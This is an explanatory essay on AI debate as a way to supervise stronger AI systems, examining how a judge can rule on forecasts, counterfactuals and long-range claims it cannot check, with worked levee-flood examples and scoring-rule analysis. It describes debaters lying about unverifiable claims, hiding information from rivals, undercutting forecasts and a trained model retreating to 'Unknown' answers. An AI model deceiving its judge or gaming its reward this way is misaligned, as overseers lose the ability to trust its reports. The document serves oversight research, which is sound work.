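# Judging forecasts and counterfactuals in AI debate when the judge cannot check them

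## How a debate settles a claim, and why a forecast cannot be settled that way

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisor cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for rival answers, and a judge, who is a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train systems that know more than the people training them. Rewarding whatever answers people approve of is simpler, but it stops working once people cannot tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability between a system and its overseer widens, so Google DeepMind's strategy has AI systems do part of the overseeing.

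### The game

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer (they may give the same one). They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so each debater benefits from finding flaws in the other's case.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, built a version of debate for mathematics problems. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on the verdicts of an AI judge.) One model plays both debaters, writing a solution as Alice and attacking it as Bob. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

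The design assumes, in the words of Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a debater who gives a false answer makes it easy for the opponent to win, and training pushes both debaters towards true answers. Irving and colleagues did not think theory alone could establish this assumption, and left it to be tested for each kind of question. Debate is mainly a training method. Once a system has learned to give answers it could defend, it can give them without a debate each time.

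A debate can be short because the debaters follow only one branch of the full case for an answer, which is a tree of arguments, objections and replies far too large for a judge to read. The branch ends in a leaf claim, the smallest claim the debate reaches, which the judge should be able to check directly. Beth Barnes, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), described one debater as having the tree in their head and the other as walking down it to look for a flawed leaf.

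Following a single branch of an argument can save the judge a lot of work. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. They then split that half in the same way, and after about thirty rounds they are arguing about one number. The judge tests whether that number is prime, without checking the others.

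The general version comes from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Let H(q, x₀, x₁, …) be the judge's verdict, yes or no, on a question q after the statements x₀, x₁ and so on. With two debaters the answer to q is yes if Alice has some opening x₀ that survives every reply x₁ from Bob:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ H(q, x₀, x₁)

More turns add more quantifiers to the formula. With enough turns and perfect play, a judge who can only make quick checks can rule correctly on every problem in the class PSPACE, roughly the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and any amount of time. The debaters supply the x's, but H stays at the end of the formula however long it gets, and somebody has to be able to evaluate it. Theorists mostly assume that somebody can. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), for example, models human judgment as an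 oracle, a black box that returns a yes or a no to any question.

### A holiday and a passport

The best-known example in Irving and colleagues is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, and a judge who stopped there would side with him because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They never discuss the beaches or other destinations such as Hawaii, because both spend their turns on the one line of argument that decides the matter.

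That line ends in a forecast. Bob cites the passport office's usual speed as a reason to expect this passport on time. The judge can look up that speed, but can't yet check whether this passport will arrive before the trip. In the original game, the debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer believe another statement could change the judge's mind. Strictly, this tests what persuades the judge rather than what is true. The difference hardly matters for a passport, because the office has handled a great many applications, the next will probably go like the others, and the traveller will find out within weeks.

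### What the judge can check

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated hard comprehension questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Debaters could say anything about a story, but they could also quote up to 250 characters of it per turn. The software highlighted these verbatim quotations, and debaters could not fake the highlighting. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

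A debate about a proof also ends at a small step that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice names a lemma as the first mistake, Bob defends it, and they continue until they disagree about one inference. The judge can see whether its conclusion follows from premises that both debaters accept, even without knowing what the words mean. Alice cannot switch to attacking another page, because she has committed herself to this being the *first* mistake. Irving and colleagues leave it to experiment whether real people are good at such checks.

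Checks like these also affect claims the judge never tests. In Kovařík and Carey's mathematical model, from *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), the world consists of many small features, and the judge can test one of them per debate. They leave lies about the features out of their analysis because, they argue, a debater never gains from a lie that the opponent can point out and the judge can test and penalise. The possibility of that one test is enough to keep debaters honest about every feature.

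If the judge cannot check a claim, nothing deters a debater from lying about it. Irving and colleagues give the extreme case: if nobody ever reveals a tossed coin, debating whether it came up heads is useless. A judge has the same problem with a forecast, because the fact that would settle it does not exist yet, or never will, and better debaters cannot change that. Kovařík and Carey name two questions on which a compelling lie might beat the truth, and both depend on how something will turn out: which restaurant to visit tonight, and which of two immigration policies is better for society.

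A longer debate would not help either. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) compare an actual debate with an imaginary exhaustive one, which would expand every argument and counterargument and send every leaf to a human judge. Their case for debate requires the exhaustive version to be mostly right, so the judges must not make large systematic errors at the leaves. They suggest measuring those errors in fields such as mathematics, where the truth is available, but warn that the result may not carry over to fields where it isn't. If the leaves are forecasts, the judges can only guess at them, even in an exhaustive debate.

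The experimental record has a matching gap, because researchers need to know the right answer to measure whether debate helped. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics for this reason. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also wrote each disputed pair of statements so that one was true and the other false. They found that debates about little-known scientific and technological developments raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, with mixed results for AI judges.

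In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to verify. It added nothing in the other two, where the critic had no such edge and the judge took the criticism as testimony to summarise. They acknowledge that five pairings is a small sample. The result is still discouraging for forecasts, because a judge who hears "the chance is 20%" can verify some of the reasons behind the number but has to take the number itself as testimony. Human judges may have the same trouble. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports, also from a small sample, that people ruled more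 accurately when they relied on physical or concrete details, but that even then the biases under study swayed them.

### The flood authority

Suppose a flood authority has to rule this year on an AI system's new plan for maintaining its levees, the embankments that hold back a river. The authority is the judge in a debate over the plan. Debater A defends the plan and puts the chance of a serious flood within twenty years at 5%. Debater B puts it at 20%.

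Much of their argument will narrow to claims the authority can check. B objects that the plan halves the number of inspections on the oldest stretch of levee, and the authority checks the schedule in the plan. A replies that this stretch has passed every inspection for fifteen years, and the authority checks the logs. B finds an arithmetic error in A's figure for peak river flow, and an engineer redoes the calculation. Afterward, the debaters may agree on every document and still estimate 5% and 20%, because they disagree about how the levee's old clay will behave in future storms.

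Even the outcome would be only weak evidence of who was right. A gave twenty years without a serious flood a 95% chance and B gave it 80%, so the absence of a flood would favour A by a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1. A flood would favour B by 4 to 1, which is stronger evidence but still far from enough to refute A.

A designer might have the debaters argue about a computer model of the river instead of its actual future. Irving and colleagues show that this works if the simulation has no randomness. The debaters repeatedly halve the disputed period until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. Irving and colleagues leave open the case where the simulation includes randomness, as a simulation of weather would. A dishonest debater could then choose the storms so that each step looks plausible even though the twenty years as a whole are wildly improbable.

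They also let a debater answer "I don't know" and win by showing that this answer is justified. For the flood, it may well be the honest answer. But the authority must still choose, because rejecting the new plan means keeping the old one.

It is useful to sort the claims left at the bottom of the debate by when the fact that decides them becomes known, which forecasters call resolution. A claim about how many levee sections will fail inspection next season resolves within months. A forecast of a serious flood within twenty years also resolves, but long after the authority has ruled. B might also argue that the old plan would have led to fewer floods. Once the authority has adopted the new plan, this is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened under a choice that nobody made, and the outcome can never be observed. A might argue that residents would approve of the plan on full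 reflection. A survey can measure what residents think now but not what they would think after perfect reflection, so this claim never resolves, whichever plan goes ahead. The sorting also depends on the ruling, because if the authority rejects the new plan, the twenty-year forecast about it becomes a counterfactual as well.

The inspection forecast is the easiest to judge, because a designer can wait until the season ends and then score both debaters with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting the probability they believe. For the twenty-year flood, that score has to wait two decades or come from a simulation. Meanwhile, the designer can check whether a debater's forecasts on related questions obey the rules of probability, or score the debater against other capable forecasters. Neither method needs an outcome, so both can also be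 used for the counterfactual and the residents' approval. For the counterfactual, the designer can also ask before the ruling for conditional forecasts, which give the chance of a flood given each plan. But only the forecast for the adopted plan can be scored, a conditional probability need not describe what a plan causes, and forecasters may distort their numbers if they know those numbers will decide the ruling. Debaters can also argue over the probabilities themselves, as they do in prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to counter obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find. The forecast of the residents' approval can never be scored against the truth, and if the other methods fail, the authority needs a way to act on a forecast that no one can check.

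### Two jobs

A substitute for checking might give the judge a reason to believe one debater over the other now, or it might give the debaters a reason to be honest during training. Checking a quotation does both, because it shows the judge who is right and penalizes the debater who misquoted. With forecasts, a substitute can do one without the other.

Scoring a forecast after twenty years would reward honesty, provided someone is still there to give the reward, but it can't help an authority that must rule this year. A consistency check can be used now, but it doesn't by itself reward honesty. Suppose B gives a 20% chance of a serious flood within twenty years and a 25% chance within ten. The authority can immediately see that these numbers are inconsistent, because a flood in the first ten years is also a flood within twenty. But a debater trained only to be consistent has no reason to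 prefer 5% to 50%, as long as its other numbers fit.

The two jobs also differ in which mistakes matter. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones, and they limit their argument to settings where a few wrong answers do little damage. The authority's setting is different because it rules on this plan only once, and a random error would hurt it as much as a systematic one. But the authority could spend months and hire a panel of experts for that single ruling, whereas a training run needs a reward for each of a very large number of debates, which rules out anything slow or expensive.

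## Scoring forecasts that resolve soon

Suppose the debaters narrow their disagreement to whether individual sections of a levee will fail next season's inspection, and that nobody repairs a section early because of the forecasts. A gives each section a 5% chance of failing, and B gives it 20%. To score them after the inspection, the designer has to choose a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a score, and the debaters will aim for whatever that formula rewards.

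### Two proper scores

The simplest formula gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to what happened. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, uses a die roll to show that this formula rewards misreporting. A forecaster who reports the true 1 in 6 chance of rolling a six averages 1/6 × 1/6 + 5/6 × 5/6, or about 0.72 points. Reporting 5% instead raises the average to 0.80, and reporting 0% raises it to 0.83.

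The Brier score, which dates from weather forecasting in 1950, avoids this problem. If the forecaster reports r, and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is (r − x)², and lower is better. A forecaster who believes the chance is p expects a score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the last term. The term before it is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the single best one. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

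The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is zero. The expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = p, so this rule is proper too.

The log and Brier scores differ most near certainty. Metaculus calculates that moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1. Training can't use an infinite penalty, so a designer who prefers the log score has to limit the allowed forecasts, as Metaculus does by accepting only those from 0.1% to 99.9%.

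### Paying the difference

A designer can keep the debate zero-sum by paying each debater the difference between the two scores. If A reports a and B reports b, A receives

(b − x)² − (a − x)²

and B receives the same amount with the sign reversed. A has no control over the first term, so A still does best by reporting what A believes. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, build on this idea, which they take from earlier work by Kilgour and Gerchak. They show that honesty remains the best policy even for a forecaster who thinks the rival is better informed. If the true chance is q, A's average payment is (b − q)² − (a − q)², so the debater closer to the truth comes out ahead.

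All this assumes that A can't influence B's number, but in a debate A talks to B. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that relative scores give forecasters a reason to hide what they know and even to mislead their rivals. They quote a top-ten Metaculus forecaster who wrote fewer comments after realising that it was better not to share, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. This conflicts with the purpose of debate, which is to bring facts into the open. If A knows that a contractor used poor clay on one stretch, A gets a better score by keeping quiet until B's number is final.

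The designer could make both debaters seal their numbers before they start arguing. A would then no longer gain by misleading B, but neither debater could use the argument to improve their numbers. Or the designer could reward each debater only for their own score. That also removes the reason to mislead, but it removes A's incentive to expose B's mistakes, which the zero-sum game was meant to provide.

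### Why paying only the winner fails

Giving the whole reward to the debater with the better score can reward lying. Suppose B reports a 20% chance that a section fails, and A also believes 20%. If A is honest, they tie. If A reports 19%, A wins whenever the section passes. By A's estimate, the lie raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, while worsening A's expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

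B can do the same by reporting 18%, and A can answer with 17%. The undercutting stops only when both report zero, because neither can go lower and a debater who goes higher wins only if the section fails. Two debaters who both believe the chance of failure is 20% would then be telling the authority that the section cannot fail.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule that picks one winner without using chance can always make honesty strictly the best choice, so a cleverer rule of that kind would not solve this problem. Such a rule can produce only finitely many patterns of winners, while a forecaster can hold infinitely many beliefs, so some dishonest report must do as well as the honest one. They suggest a lottery instead. With two debaters, A would win with probability ½ + ½ × (B's Brier score − A's Brier score), so the best way for a debater to raise their chance of winning is to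 lower their own Brier score. If A reports 5% and B reports 20%, A would win 52% of the time if the section passes and 37% if it fails. If B's 20% is correct, B would win only about 51% of these lotteries.

The lottery is useful when there is one prize to award. A training run doesn't need it, because a reward can be any number. Kenton and colleagues, for example, used fractions of the judge's votes as their debaters' rewards, and a designer could use the score difference instead.

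People have exploited contests that reward only the top places. Witkowski and colleagues cite Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball results. Landgraf modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. A forecaster can also bet on something that affects many questions at once. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a system forecasting 2025 American politics before the 2024 election. If the system treated one election result as certain, it would have a fair chance of beating every honest rival. In the levee example, a forecaster could do the same by treating a dry season as certain.

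*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that such tricks can still work in contests with many questions, contrary to a long-held belief. In the paper's example, one forecaster knows whether the chance of each event is 10% or 90%, while the rivals know nothing and report 50%. With 32 or more events, the expert is more likely to win by reporting 30% and 70% than by honestly reporting 10% and 90%. This makes the expert's average score worse but steadier, which protects a lead. A forecaster who is behind gains by exaggerating instead.

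They also prove the more hopeful result that two forecasters will be roughly honest if they are closely matched, neither can be sure of the outcome, and there are a large number of claims. A debate in which one model plays both sides seems to meet the first two conditions, but not necessarily the third.

### How many claims it takes

Suppose B is right, and each section really does have a 20% chance of failing. The Brier scores for one section are then:

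| | A reports 5% | B reports 20% | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section fails | 0.9025 | 0.64 | 0.2625 |
| Section passes | 0.0025 | 0.04 | −0.0375 |
| Average at a true chance of 20% | 0.1825 | 0.16 | 0.0225 |

B is better on average, but A gets the better score on any section that passes, which is four out of five. The two possible differences lie 0.3 apart, so the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12 per claim, more than five times the average advantage. Over n independent claims, the standard error of the average is 0.12/√n. For the advantage of 0.0225 to equal two standard errors, the designer needs

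n = (2 × 0.12 / 0.0225)² ≈ 114

claims. Even then, luck makes it only an even bet that the measured gap will reach two standard errors. To make that happen four times in five takes about 230 claims. The log score is somewhat more efficient in this case, and needs about 80 claims where the Brier score needs 114.

The number of claims needed also depends on the true chance. If it is 5%, the results vary less and 34 claims are enough. If it is 12.5%, halfway between the two reports, both debaters are equally wrong and no amount of data will separate them by Brier score.

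The hopeful result from Monroe and colleagues doesn't hold with these numbers. Their proof requires the total score difference to have a standard deviation above 4, which takes more than 1,100 claims if each has a standard deviation of 0.12. By then B would lead by about 25 points, or six standard deviations, and both debaters would be sure who was winning.

The count of 114 also assumes that the claims are independent, but the sections of one levee system are not, because they share a river, storms and probably inspectors. In the extreme case that Witkowski and colleagues describe, every event is a copy of the first, so the rest add no information. Even if the results of each pair of sections have a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand sections give the designer about as much information as ten independent claims.

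One levee system therefore can't supply the data. The designer has to collect claims from many rivers, or from other subjects, and the total measures how well each debater forecasts in general. B's good record is a reason to trust B about this levee only if the levee is similar enough to what B forecast before. For the twenty-year flood, it is also unclear whether accuracy over months carries over to decades. Luck in single debates is less of a problem for training, because it largely cancels out over many debates.

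### Rare events

The authority cares most about rare events, but skill hardly changes a Brier score on them. A forecaster who always reports the correct base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b). That score is 0.25 when b is 50% but only 0.0475 when b is 5%, which leaves much less room to improve.

Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions about rare events and 50 coin-flip questions, where lower scores are better. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no special knowledge of the coin-flip questions, and averages about 0.125. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but lowers its score on the coin-flip questions from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.1. The second forecaster scores better, although a flood authority would much rather hire the first.

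Small probabilities are slow to test for the same reason. A levee section with a 1% chance of failing each year calls for a different plan from one with a 0.1% chance. But if the true chance is 1%, reporting 0.1% adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, and separating the two forecasts by two standard errors takes almost 2,000 independent claims.

Calibration, which measures whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, can also mislead. Paleka and colleagues show this with a papal election. A forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another who gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, is much more useful but has worse calibration, because 20% of those forecasts came true. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together. For a levee, it would also make sense to score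 the rare failures separately.

### Why past questions leak their answers

Collecting hundreds of results takes time, even when each claim resolves within a few months. To save time, researchers often pick a past date, try to keep all later information from the model, and ask it about events that have happened since. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answers can still reach the model.

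Sometimes a model can work out the answer from the fact that someone is asking. Suppose a researcher in 2026 tests a model on whether a levee will breach before 2040. The researcher can grade the question in 2026 only if the levee has already breached, so the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had answers that a model could get this way. They recommend keeping only questions that the researcher could already grade whichever answer turned out to be true.

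Search engines are another source of leaks. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and asked only for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous during the pandemic. Even when the pages are old, their ranking reflects what people cared about later. Some pages also have the wrong date or include newer material next to an old article.

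A model's training data may extend past the cutoff its developer states. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, normally responded that it had no information about any meeting between Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of the two leaders' meeting that month. The researchers acknowledge that it may have guessed the date from earlier reports. It is safer to test a model only on events after its release, and to give it a fixed archive of old news instead of a live search engine.

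### How well AI systems forecast now

Live tests avoid these leaks because nobody knows the answers yet. The best-known is ForecastBench, where AI systems compete with superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The one-sided p-value for the hypothesis of equal accuracy was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These values are too high to reject equal accuracy, but that doesn't prove the systems are as accurate as superforecasters.

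The 39 superforecasters in this comparison made forecasts only once, in July 2024, while the AI systems have mostly answered newer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, adds that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. It also notes that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices in its prompts. In a prediction market people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, so a system could score well by repeating the prices it was given.

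In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked how much information ForecastBench entries added to market prices. About half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and for these, forecasters see a price from ten days before the forecast is due. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by copying that price. After a correction for multiple tests, none did significantly better. The Cassi system and the median superforecaster came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction.

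The most important part of this analysis for debate compares ForecastBench's own baseline models with and without the market price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, these models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. No market trades on whether a particular stretch of levee will pass its inspection, so A and B would have no price to use. The leading systems have search tools and other aids that the baseline models lack, and may do much better without a price, but Dominus had no matching comparison for them.

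A second live test, with more recent human forecasts, had a similar result. In FutureEval, Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported in December that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from significant (p = 0.935). They had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. On Metaculus's usual scale, a point is a hundredth of a unit of log score, so a lead of 0.26 means the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability about 0.3% higher in relative terms. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

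Other results from 2026 support this. In August, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that the open problem is how quickly this success fades on other kinds of questions.

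A flood authority with no special forecasting skill should therefore not expect to improve on a good AI system's short-range forecasts by overruling them. Questions about a single levee are less like the ones in these tests, because they have no market price and get little news coverage. For those questions, the authority would still want to see the debaters' records on similar claims.

### Training on resolved outcomes

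Scores can also serve as training rewards, and the designer doesn't always have to wait for events to happen. A model knows nothing about events after its training data ends, so researchers can ask it to forecast events whose outcomes they already know. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, this way on outcomes in the news.

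Chandak and colleagues had a language model write about 745,000 questions from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One question asked who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. Filtering left 52,183 questions. Leakage was a serious problem here too, since over 40% of the questions chosen in an earlier step contained the answer. When the researchers trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. When they used 10,000 fully filtered questions instead, it improved.

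For each question, the model gave an answer and a probability q that the answer was right. Chandak and colleagues first tried a reward based on the Brier score, 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This score is proper, but a model that honestly reports a probability p has an expected reward of only p². For an answer with a 5% chance of being right, that is only 0.0025. The model learned to answer "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time.

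They then added one extra point for every right answer. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so honest reporting still gives the best expected score, but the same 5% guess now scores 0.0525 on average. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved. A designer who scores debaters on hard questions could have the same problem, because a proper score rewards honest reporting without necessarily giving a model much reason to look for a better answer.

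The final test used 302 questions from May to August 2025, all from news outlets that had not supplied any training questions. The trained model, with 8 billion parameters, had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about fifteen times its size. The same training raised the accuracy of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 25 percentage points.

Single outcomes are still a noisy way to teach probabilities. On any one roll of a die, a model that correctly gives a six a 1 in 6 chance will score lower than a model that was certain of the result and happened to be right. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, avoided this noise by rewarding a model for matching current market prices on 512 questions. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model matched those prices better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But this method needs a market, and it can teach a model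 only the probabilities already reflected in its prices. Chandak and colleagues had about a hundred times as many questions, so the noise had far more chance to average out.

They trained a single forecaster, so their results don't show what would happen if two debaters were trained this way and could mislead each other. They also tested the model on questions that resolve as late as 2028. These had no outcomes to score yet, so they checked whether the model's answers to related questions were consistent, and found that training had improved consistency by 44% on one measure and 19% on another.

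## Waiting for the outcome, or simulating it

A designer who can wait for the outcome can use deferred resolution, which scores a twenty-year forecast the same way as a forecast about next season's inspections. Before the authority rules on the plan, it records that A said 5% and B said 20%, defines exactly what will count as a serious flood, and specifies which records will be used to check whether one happened. It withholds the reward until 2046, when someone looks up what happened, calculates the two Brier scores and rewards the debaters. The scoring is easy, but almost every other part of the procedure gets harder over twenty years.

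### The price of a late reward

Suppose first that the debaters are people and the reward is money. At 5% interest, $100 due in twenty years is worth 100/1.05²⁰, or about $38, today. The authority can put $38 aside now and let it grow, so the delay costs it nothing extra. But the delay shrinks the present value of every possible payment by the same factor, so a debater still does best by reporting honestly but loses less by lying. A debater who believes the probability is 20% and reports 5% loses 0.0225 in expected Brier score if the authority pays immediately, and the equivalent of only 0.0085 if it pays in 2046. A modest bribe from someone who wants the plan approved could exceed that loss.

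The date of payment can also distort the forecast. Suppose the authority pays as soon as the question settles. A flood in year ten settles it in year ten, while the absence of a flood settles it only in year twenty, so the money arrives sooner if there is a flood and is worth more. Let d₁ be today's value of a dollar paid after a flood, and d₀ today's value of a dollar paid after twenty years without one. A debater who believes the chance is p now does best by reporting

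r = p·d₁ / (p·d₁ + (1 − p)·d₀)

If any flood would come in year ten, d₁ is 0.61 and d₀ is 0.38, and a debater who believes the chance of a flood is 20% should report 29%. The authority can avoid this distortion by paying on the same day in 2046 whatever happens, or by adding interest to the later payments.

The problem is more basic for an AI debater, because its reward is an adjustment to its parameters. Developers replace their models every year or two, so by 2046 nobody will have a reason to adjust the model that forecast 20%. A later developer can turn the outcome into a training question, as Chandak and colleagues did with recent news, but that would train a future model and would not make the 2026 debater more honest.

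### Forecasts that nobody can grade

Someone also has to be able to tell, in 2046, whether the forecast came true. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, makes long-range forecasts about its own grants and wanted to know how far to trust them. Its *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes an attempt to grade old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. The foundation learned little, mostly because of how people had written the forecasts down.

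Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988", with no indication of how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Researchers whom Open Philanthropy hired to grade it found two sources for the true figure, but they gave substantially different numbers, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

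Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities, or used words like "possibly" and "likely" instead of numbers. Few of the forecasts had a simple baseline, such as a continued trend, to compare them with. As far as Open Philanthropy could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies ever went back to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

A debate avoids some of this because A and B both give numbers for the same question, so each can be compared with the other. The wording is still a problem. The authority might define a serious flood as river water entering at least a hundred homes behind its levees before the end of 2046, but by then the homes may be gone, or the agency that counts flooded homes may have stopped counting. Worse, the authority may drop the plan in 2035 and rebuild the levee. The forecast was about twenty years under the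 plan, so it could then no longer have an outcome.

### What happened when people waited 25 years

Open Philanthropy thought the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest to avoiding these problems. Tetlock collected long-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year ones came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

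Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues picked things that change slowly, so that the task would be neither hopeless nor trivial. They counted people as experts if they had worked or published on the topic. Most of the others specialized in something else.

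| | Nuclear proliferation | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| 25-year questions | 42 | 40 |
| Changes that happened | 5 | 9 |
| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

On proliferation, the experts did clearly better. They beat a formula that always reported the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known at the time. When they put a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they weren't simply raising false alarms. On borders, expertise made no significant difference, although both groups beat the formula. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on proliferation.

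So some people could forecast some things 25 years ahead, which several sceptics had thought impossible. But the proliferation result depends heavily on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. These countries account for five changes because two of them appeared in both years' questions. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so they could not have given A's 5%. Zero made up 65% of their answers. Tetlock and colleagues warn that they asked easy questions about a calm period of history.

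The forecasters had also been promised anonymity, and none of them was working in 1988 for a payment due in 2013. The study is therefore evidence about their skill, but it can't show whether a reward due in 25 years makes anyone more honest.

A good forecasting question should pass what Tetlock and colleagues call the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. Some of their own questions did not pass. For instance, India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, so one could argue that it was already a declared nuclear power by the early 1990s. Rescoring the answers that way left the five-year results about the same. Counting the border between China and India as changed raised the average 25-year error on borders from 0.15 to 0.17 for both groups. One disputed answer makes little difference among forty questions, but the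 flood authority has only one question, and deciding differently whether the water counted as a serious flood would reverse the result.

The most worrying finding for the authority comes from participants' 1997 estimates of the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, the proliferation experts put it at 11% on average and the others at 18%. No one used one, so the experts scored better, with an average Brier score of 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues then calculated that if nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. Whoever gives a rare disaster the lowest probability will look like the best forecaster until it happens, and this applies to debater A as much as to the experts.

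### Whether a short record can stand in for a long one

The authority may not have to wait the full twenty years. If the risk is the same every year, A's 5% amounts to about 0.26% a year and B's 20% to about 1.1%, and the designer can score both forecasts after one year. This gets the first result sooner, which is useful if the authority can still change its plan, but it adds no information. If B is right, separating the two forecasts by two standard errors on the Brier score takes about 2,400 independent levee-years, equivalent to watching 120 levees for twenty years.

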